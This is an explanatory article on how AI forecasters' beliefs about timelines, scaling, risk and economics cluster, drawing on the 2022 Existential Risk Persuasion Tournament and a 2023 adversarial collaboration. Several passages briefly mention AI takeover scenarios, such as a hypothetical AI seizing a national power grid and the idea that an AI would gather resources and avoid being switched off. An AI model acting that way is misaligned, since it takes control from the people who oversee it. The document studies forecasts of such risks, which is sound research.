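# How AI forecasters' beliefs about timelines, scaling, risk and economics cluster: the empirical evidence

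## What it means for forecasters' beliefs to cluster, and how a study can show it

AI forecasters put dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what will happen as a result. People who know the technology well and people with good forecasting records disagree widely about these things. Commentators often sort them into two camps, one that expects powerful AI soon and fears it, and one that expects it late, if ever, and worries much less. Each camp is defined by several beliefs, and researchers can test whether these go together by asking the same people about each one separately.

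### The beliefs and the people who hold them

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI mainly to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Beliefs about scaling concern whether present designs will reach that level with more computing power and data, or whether someone must first invent a different approach. Beliefs about catastrophic risk concern the chance that AI kills a large part of humanity, or all of it. Economic beliefs concern how fast AI will change output, jobs and the way firms work.

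These beliefs might cluster because one can support another. Someone who thinks that scaling is enough can project a date from the growth of computing budgets, and the date will probably be early. An early date leaves less time for safety research, which is a reason to put the risk higher. But a forecaster can hold any one of these beliefs without the next. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", who may accept an early date for the technology and still expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later, because factories, regulators and organisations change slowly. They sort expert opinion into three archetypes, including this one, and call them ideal types. They also treat how fast AI improves after reaching human level and how fast the economy adopts it as separate questions. An archetype shows that a set of positions is coherent, but it is not evidence that people actually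 hold those positions together. Sarma and colleagues allow that individual experts may mix archetypes.

Wording also matters, most of all in questions about risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about an "existential catastrophe", which they defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In an earlier tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. A person can, without contradiction, give a low probability for the first and a much higher one for the second.

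Two kinds of participant appear often in this research. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-run forecasting questions. Domain experts take part because of their knowledge of AI or another risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* makes the same distinction, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two groups generalists and specialists.

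Neither a good forecasting record nor domain expertise fully qualifies someone to forecast long-term AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on human forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, whereas a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 covers most of a century. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, notes that its respondents have no known special skill at forecasting. The two groups also overlap, since several of the people Rosenberg and colleagues recruited as domain experts had strong public records of accuracy on short-run questions.

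A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. *Double Crux*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One believes the lake has crocodiles and the other does not, and either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded that the other was right about the crocodiles.

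Researchers define "crux" in slightly different ways. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), who study the reasoning of language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, count something as a crux only if forecasts disagree on it and a different answer could have altered the conclusion. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, require only that the answer would shift a belief about the larger question, whether or not anyone disagrees. Rosenberg and colleagues add a condition about likelihood. Suppose a person would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 50% if an AI system seized control of a national power grid by 2030, but thinks the chance of that is one in ten thousand. They would call this a "red flag". It makes a poor crux because the person will almost certainly learn very little from it by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would matter in expectation,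 and scored them by value of information (how far an answer should move one person) and value of discrimination (how far it should move two people together or apart).

### Three things that go by the name of clustering

People who write that beliefs about AI cluster may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who say that forecasters' beliefs cluster may mean that groups differ on average. For example, superforecasters and domain experts may have different average views on timelines or risk. To show this, a researcher needs only the two averages and an estimate of the spread within each group.

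Clustering may mean co-variation, where people who hold one belief more strongly tend to hold another more strongly too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses the word in this sense. It describes two world views among AI experts, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, as clusters of strongly correlated beliefs. The evidence for this kind of clustering is a correlation across individuals, regardless of which group they belong to.

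Or they may mean dependence, where one person's answer to a question rests on that same person's answer to another. The evidence for this is a conditional forecast, the probability a person gives to one event on the supposition that another has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants suppose that a given question had resolved positively by 2030, and then give their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Write A for the supposed event and C for the catastrophe. A consistent forecaster's overall figure is then the average of two conditional figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

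P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

Dai and colleagues base their measure of a good crux on the same identity. The further apart the two conditional probabilities are, the more the person's view of C depends on A, and if they are equal, it doesn't depend on A at all.

Two beliefs can be positively correlated across a whole sample but negatively correlated within each group, as an invented example shows. Two experts give AGI by 2050 chances of 60% and 80%, and give catastrophe 14% and 10%. Two generalists give AGI 40% and 60%, and catastrophe 6% and 2%. The experts' averages are higher by 20 points for AGI and 8 points for catastrophe. Across all four people, the correlation between the two forecasts is about 0.3, but within each pair, the person more confident of AGI is less worried about catastrophe. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between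 the groups, and it would mislead anyone who used it to guess which of the two experts was more worried.

Beliefs can also correlate along a smooth range of opinion with no camps. If superforecasters and experts are spread along that range in the same way, their averages will be identical even though the beliefs correlate.

Dependence is the hardest of the three to infer from the others. Suppose everyone in a survey thinks that catastrophe is possible only if AGI arrives, and everyone gives AGI an 80% chance. Each person's view of the risk depends heavily on AGI, but the survey would find no correlation between the two beliefs because everyone gives AGI the same probability. Two beliefs can also correlate across a thousand people even if none of them would revise one on learning the truth about the other. They may have picked up both from the same friends.

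### Would the gap survive an answer?

Conditional forecasts can also help show how much of a disagreement comes from different answers to one underlying question. Researchers ask both sides to assume the same answer to that question, then check whether their forecasts still differ. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two groups who disagree about how soon AI will be able to write code to improve itself, but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. If both groups assume that AI can already do this, they should give similar estimates of the risk.

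Three invented forecasters illustrate the test. Each gives a probability that AGI arrives by 2100 and a probability that, if it does, AI causes a catastrophe by then. For simplicity, all three rule out such a catastrophe without AGI.

| | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe, supposing AGI | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Ben | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Cara | 80% | 1.25% | 1% |

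A survey that asked only for the last column would group Ben and Cara together, each 19 percentage points below Ada. But if AGI arrives, Ada goes from 20% to 25% and Ben goes from 1% to the same 25%, because he already agreed with her about what AGI would do and disagreed only about whether anyone would build it. Cara goes from 1% to only 1.25%, so the gap between her and Ada grows to 23.75 points.

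If the century ends without AGI, all three figures fall to zero, and Ada and Cara agree. Both put the chance of that at 20%. The gap they should expect after learning whether AGI arrives is therefore 80% of 23.75 points, which is 19 points, the same as today. Whether AGI arrives is a crux for each of them, because the answer would change her own figure, but learning it would not reduce the disagreement they should expect.

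Ada and Ben have a resolvable disagreement, one that an observable event is expected to shrink. Ada and Cara have a deep disagreement, also called a worldview disagreement, which remains after both have the same answers to the factual questions they named. Ben and Cara agree today but would be almost 24 points apart if AGI arrived.

The test can show only that a disagreement is deep relative to the questions somebody has thought to ask. Ada and Cara may differ because Ada expects advanced systems to resist being switched off and Cara does not. If they also assumed the same answer to that question, the gap might close, which would suggest that they disagreed about a fact rather than in their worldviews. Rosenberg and colleagues count a difference as fundamental only if it underlies such factual disputes, for instance a difference in how far people trust a given kind of argument or how resilient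 they think humanity is.

If AGI arrives in 2095, Ada and Ben will have disagreed for most of the century, even if its arrival then settles the question. This is why Rosenberg and colleagues treat differences over what will happen by 2030 separately from differences over the longer run. People may also imagine different things when asked to suppose that powerful AI exists. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out that two people can accept the same careful definition of powerful AI and still differ over how much more capable the machines have become. Some of their remaining disagreement may therefore be about capability.

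### Who takes part, and which belief came first

How strongly beliefs seem to cluster depends a good deal on whom the researchers invite. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why people disagree, so they recruited eleven participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and eleven whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They recruited no one from the middle, which Karger said "accentuated" the disagreement. The design is sensible for finding out what divides two sides, but the distance between the groups is partly the researchers' choice, and the study cannot show how many people in the wider field hold either group's views.

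Selection of this kind also inflates correlations. Suppose that two beliefs have a correlation of r in the whole population, that the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, and that a researcher selects people by their answer on one belief so that its spread becomes k times as large. The correlation in the selected sample is then

r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Suppose timelines and risk have a modest correlation of 0.3, and answers on risk follow a bell curve. Keeping only the most worried tenth and the least worried tenth of forecasters makes the spread of those answers about 1.8 times as large and raises the correlation to about 0.49. No one's beliefs have changed, but the researcher has left out the people in the middle, whose answers on risk are the least informative about their timelines.

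Two further effects are harder to quantify. Many of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and the researchers wanted people who could present the concerned view clearly. Good advocates probably have more coherent opinions than the average worried researcher, and people who share a professional network have often read the same things. The skeptical group's 1% cut-off admits both people who doubt the technology and people who doubt the danger, and a median for the group would hide that difference.

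Even in a perfectly representative sample, a correlation does not show which belief came first. Short timelines may make people worry, or worry may lead people to follow AI closely, notice each advance and shorten their timelines. Both may also come from something else. Karger suggested that beliefs about risk may come from a general sense of how fragile or resilient the world is, which need not have anything to do with AI. Similarly, if people who have read little about AI safety are less worried, reading may have changed minds, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read. Conditional forecasts help by showing how a person's beliefs connect now, but they do not show how the person came to hold them. They are also guesses about a future change of mind that may not happen as predicted.

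Studies differ in which of these things they can show. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts answer a long list of questions for rewards, which allows comparisons between groups and correlations across people. An adversarial collaboration brings together people chosen for their opposing views to work out what would change their minds, relying largely on conditional forecasts. Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people, usually only once, and are well suited to studying which beliefs vary together, though noise in the answers can hide these patterns. Repeated panels question experts and economists over months or years to track which opinions change and when. Researchers can also score forecasts whose questions have resolved, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

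## The 2022 tournament: superforecasters and experts on timelines and risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to the end of October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It gave superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risk the same questions and paid them to debate the answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. The full tournament report lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. These add up to 80 experts, so someone may have swapped the two totals.

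### How the tournament worked

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, so the answers must be known reasonably soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this makes such tournaments a poor fit for existential risk, where feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Tournaments also cannot reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because no forecasters would survive to receive a prize.

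For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. The organisers also rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve sooner and gave prizes for good written explanations.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants wrote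 more than five million words of explanation and argument.

### The gap on AI risk

The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and they counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction.

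Individual forecasts in both groups differed from these medians. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at one in a million, but at the first stage at least one superforecaster put it at 21.9%, and some put it at exactly zero.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) found that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the overall gap between the groups, and that they disagreed most about AI. Hadshar found that the standard deviation of estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters over the tournament and rose by 35% among AI experts. However, only nine AI experts answered that question, so one person's change of mind could have produced much of the increase.

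In the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues found the lack of convergence puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, since each side should then have learned from the other. They found it less puzzling if people mostly look for support for what they already believe, especially when no result will ever embarrass them. Fatigue may also have contributed. Superforecasters and experts did not share a team until the third stage, and some participants recalled that they had lost interest by then, after months in the tournament.

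The two groups differed much less about priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. A forecaster could give this answer while thinking extinction from AI very unlikely, if they also thought too few people were working on it. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

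### Timelines and shorter-run forecasts

The groups disagreed less about how AI would develop. The table gives median forecasts from the tournament and from a survey the organisers ran in the months after it.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | 2030 |
| AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
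| Advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 20% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |
| The same growth question (later survey) | 3% | 5% |

In the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The organisers used the judgement of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, to settle whether AGI had arrived.

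The experts expected each AI milestone sooner than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were much closer on AI progress than on extinction, where their estimates differed eightfold. Karger called their agreement on AI progress remarkable. Counting from 2022, the superforecasters expected the Olympiad medal to take 13 years and the experts expected 8. The figures were 28 and 16 years for the bestsellers, and 38 and 24 for advanced AI. The superforecasters' estimates were 1.6 to 1.75 times as long as the experts', which looks like a consistent disagreement about the speed of progress.

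Even this difference mostly disappeared on questions about the near future. The organisers, quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Extinction Tournament*, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of how AI would perform in 2030 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. They concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting progress to stall.

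Karger and colleagues found something similar among individuals. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. If belief in fast progress and belief in danger formed a single cluster, these participants should also have stood out on the near-term questions. The evidence is limited because each shorter-run question went to only some of the participants. Still, it suggests that near-term events would not easily have shown which side was right about the long run. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the near-term questions that had resolved, the two groups did about equally well.

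Beliefs about scaling came up mainly in the written arguments. Teams arguing for long timelines said that the gains from larger models might run out and that AGI would need new breakthroughs, while those arguing for short timelines said the gains might continue. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that less worried participants tended to be more confident that these gains would slow. This came from research staff's summary of millions of words of discussion, which Karger warned was filtered through their own understanding. It suggests that views on scaling and risk were linked in the arguments, but nobody measured how strongly.

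The timeline forecasts also depended heavily on wording. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in the later survey. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation, which may be a higher standard. But some answers were inconsistent even when the definition stayed the same. Superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and a 3.75% chance that it would do so before 2070. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, almost the same deadline. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

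Karger said economic growth was one of the sharpest disagreements outside the risk questions, and he saw it as a key mechanism behind the disagreement about risk. Someone who expects society to absorb AI slowly, under regulation, will expect neither explosive growth nor disaster. The idea makes sense, but the estimate of the experts' view rests on a very small sample. Among the AI experts who answered the later survey, only five had answered the growth question in the tournament, and their median was 25%. The 23 AI experts who answered the same question in the survey gave a median of 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. For experts of all kinds, the median fell less, from 16.9% among ten people to 10% among 58. The experts probably did think explosive growth was more likely than the superforecasters did, but the gap may be much smaller than 22 percentage points.

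### Supposing that AGI arrives

In the later survey, the organisers asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and then give the probability of human extinction by 2100. They asked the same question about transformative AI, defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The comparison below uses tournament forecasts only from people who also answered the survey, so the starting figures are a little lower than those above.

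| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no supposition | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Supposing transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3 |

On either supposition, the superforecasters more than doubled their forecast. Assuming that AGI had arrived, they raised it from 0.38% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 3% to 6%. The gap between the groups therefore nearly doubled, from 2.62 to 5 percentage points, although the experts' forecast fell from about eight times the superforecasters' to six times. Comparing the superforecasters' 1% with the experts' headline 3% would wrongly suggest that the gap narrows, because only the 1% assumes AGI.

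These figures also allow an estimate of how much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether AGI will arrive by 2070. The survey did not include the probability of extinction without AGI by 2070, but the weighted-average formula for conditional forecasts gives it from the other numbers:

Superforecasters: 0.225% = 13% × 1% + 87% × 0.11%

AI experts: 2% = 20% × 6% + 80% × 1%

If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and kept their other views, their forecast of extinction would rise from 0.225% to about 0.29%, closing less than 4% of the gap between the groups. If they instead kept their own 13% and adopted the experts' forecasts of extinction with and without AGI by 2070, their overall forecast would rise to 1.65%, closing about 80% of the gap. The two groups are more like Ada and Cara, who agreed about whether AGI would come but not about what it would do,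 than like Ada and Ben.

This calculation is rough, because group medians need not be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities should be, and only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions. The wording also differed. In the tournament, the organisers asked about extinction caused by AI, but in the survey they asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so one who read the survey question literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI added any danger. Part or all of the quadrupling may therefore come from the change in the question. The two groups would still disagree, because the experts' answer to the same question was six times as high.

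The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. If AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2200 was 3%, and the AI experts' was 7%. When the condition was transformative AI instead, the medians were 3% and 5%. Some superforecasters may therefore have thought that AI would take longer to become dangerous, even after AGI arrived.

The written arguments about catastrophe were also largely about what would happen once powerful AI existed. Less worried participants pointed out how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. They expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and thought people would refuse to put AI in charge of anything critical. More worried participants thought people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that a sudden jump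 in ability might leave little time to correct mistakes.

Alexander guessed that many superforecasters expected human-level AI but doubted that far more capable AI would soon follow, and that this might explain much of the gap in forecasts of catastrophe. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, thought about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact concerned how powerful it would become this century. Both were guessing, since the organisers had not asked about AI far beyond human ability.

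### Were the experts more pessimistic in general?

Participants in the tournament also forecast other dangers, so we can test whether the experts gave higher figures for AI simply because they gave higher figures for every risk. If so, the gap would be weak evidence about AI. In this comparison, the experts are AI specialists in the AI rows, nuclear specialists in the nuclear row, and experts of every kind in the all-cause rows.

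| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

Karger had thought that experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were less careful with small probabilities, but the two groups gave almost identical answers about natural causes. They also largely agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Experts gave an 8% chance of a severe pandemic from a non-engineered pathogen, and superforecasters gave 4%. Alexander observed that the groups gave similar forecasts where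 there was a clear historical record and disagreed about events that had never happened.

But in relative terms, the gap on AI was hardly unusual. Nuclear specialists thought nuclear extinction about seven times as likely as superforecasters did, almost the same multiple as for AI. The gap on AI was larger in percentage points because both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Karger also said that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, which suggests that their forecasts reflected something more general than their opinions about AI. Experts seem to have been more pessimistic than superforecasters about unprecedented disasters caused by people, and AI was the largest example.

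Selection could also produce that pattern. People who find extinction from nuclear weapons or AI plausible are more likely to spend a career studying it. About 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The tournament cannot separate the effect of the experts' knowledge from the effect of the concern that may have led them to acquire it.

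### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Within both groups, those who did this better gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among all AI experts, but 3% among the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts of it.

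The people with the best judgement may have been the least worried. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. A participant who did this would best predict the two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe if their own forecast lay between 2.13% and 12%. The best-scoring AI experts gave 3%, so they could have scored well without special insight. This does not explain the best-scoring superforecasters. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, well below the medians of both groups, so they must have recognised that other people were more worried than they were.

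The superforecasters as a group also scored better than the experts, but this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their advantage may reflect how well they knew one another, and it isn't a strong reason to trust their lower estimates of risk.

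### Objections to the tournament

Several participants complained that much of the discussion was poor. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread people's attention too thinly, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. One participant recalled that only about a third of the members of one group joined the discussion. Others remembered baffling answers, including higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

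A few careless answers have little effect on a median, and people who were not trying are unlikely to have agreed so closely on natural risks. The finding that participants rarely persuaded each other is harder to defend, since people who barely talked had little chance to change each other's minds. The best reply is that few minds changed even among the most active participants, as the organisers said in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 follow-up, which covered only AI, also found little movement.

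McCluskey also said he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and the organisers counted 32 AI specialists among the experts, including well-published researchers from leading laboratories. But his objection is serious for the timeline forecasts, because the AI experts' medians come from only nine people for the date of advanced AI and five for the probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Experts of all kinds gave almost the same answers as the AI experts (2046 and 45.5%), so the small number of specialists probably doesn't explain why experts and superforecasters differed. With so few specialists, though, these figures are a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers in general believed in 2022.

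Another objection is that the organisers may have influenced the answers by listing seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the background material. Four of these were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction was not far from that, at 3%. The wording of a question can greatly affect estimates of such small probabilities. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% with one format and one in 15 million with another, which used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events.

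Superforecasters saw the same list, however, and gave final estimates far below the figures on it. If the list had pulled everyone towards 5%, it would have brought the groups' estimates closer together. It could have produced the gap only by influencing the experts much more, which is possible but doubtful, since many of them already had views on the subject. One participant, whose own figure was 22%, suspected that the list had lowered people's estimates by making anything above 10% look extreme. The more serious worry is that both groups' figures are too high or too low by an unknown amount. Karger accepted that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and nobody asked the tournament's participants the same questions again in the form of odds.

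The forecasts also predate ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Alexander calculated that a proportional rise would bring the superforecasters' estimate to about 5%, still less than half the AI experts' estimate from before the new models appeared. When the organisers went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

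## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: what eight weeks of argument left unresolved

Critics of the tournament could still say that superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI because they had hardly discussed it, or because nobody had made a compelling case for worry. The Forecasting Research Institute designed a follow-up partly to test these explanations. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues had 22 people spend eight weeks debating only AI.

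### Who argued, and how

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers chose them for their low forecasts and the quality of their written reasoning in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended advocates for one side of the debate. This helped to answer the complaint about weak advocates, but it also meant that the funder's idea of a good advocate influenced who argued that side.

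The researchers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

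The project spent more time on the concerned side's case than on the skeptics'. Before the debate began, the researchers asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. If the skeptics' forecasts were low because they hadn't properly heard the arguments, this was a good opportunity for those forecasts to rise.

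### How far the forecasts moved

They barely rose. The table shows each group's forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

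The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

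Much of the change in the concerned group's forecasts may have had little to do with the skeptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited the policy response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, and one gave no explanation.

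The effects of outside events are hard to separate from those of the debate, though. One of the three who mentioned policy went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about how society would regulate AI, which the skeptics kept bringing up. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without joining the debate.

These changes also cast some doubt on participants' ability to predict their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet some cut their forecasts substantially within weeks because policymakers were paying more attention. Rosenberg and colleagues list this inconsistency among the study's limitations.

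The two sides disagreed about whether AI would kill most of humanity, not just about whether a few people would survive. The researchers asked both groups for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32%, and the median skeptic said 1%. The skeptics' figure was about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone did matter to their forecasts.

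The label "skeptic" can also mislead, because several skeptics thought their own forecasts were alarmingly high. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. A survey that asked people only whether they were worried about AI might have classed these two as concerned.

Elsewhere in science, too, adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side giving in. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration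 replied to the survey, so these answers probably come from the more successful projects.

Those scholars had also run studies together and had new data, while the participants in the AI debate had only each other's arguments about events decades away. It would have been surprising if the participants had moved much further, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that either side was unusually stubborn. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared in *Risk Analysis* with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

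### Did each side understand the other?

At the end of the project, the researchers asked both skeptics and concerned participants to name the three best arguments on each side. They compared the arguments each group gave for its own position with those the other group attributed to it.

The answers largely matched. Both groups said the skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably find ways to control AI. Both said the concerned side argued that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to give an advanced AI the right goals, and that competition makes developers careless. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

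The researchers' list of the skeptics' own arguments includes the claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, but that claim is missing from their list of what concerned participants took the skeptics to be arguing. A few concerned participants did mention delay, and one thought it was the skeptics' most interesting point. Since timing turned out to be one of the main differences between the groups, one would expect more of the concerned participants to have mentioned it.

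The skeptics' summaries of the concerned participants' views showed a similar mismatch. Concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The researchers' list of the skeptics' summaries leaves this out and adds that people should be cautious about terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might not accept this as a summary of their position, because they don't think catastrophe is especially unlikely.

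Naming an opponent's arguments is also fairly easy after eight weeks of practising on calls. A participant could repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone found it convincing. In a stricter test, skeptics would write out the full case for concern, and concerned readers would try to distinguish it from one written by someone who shared their view.

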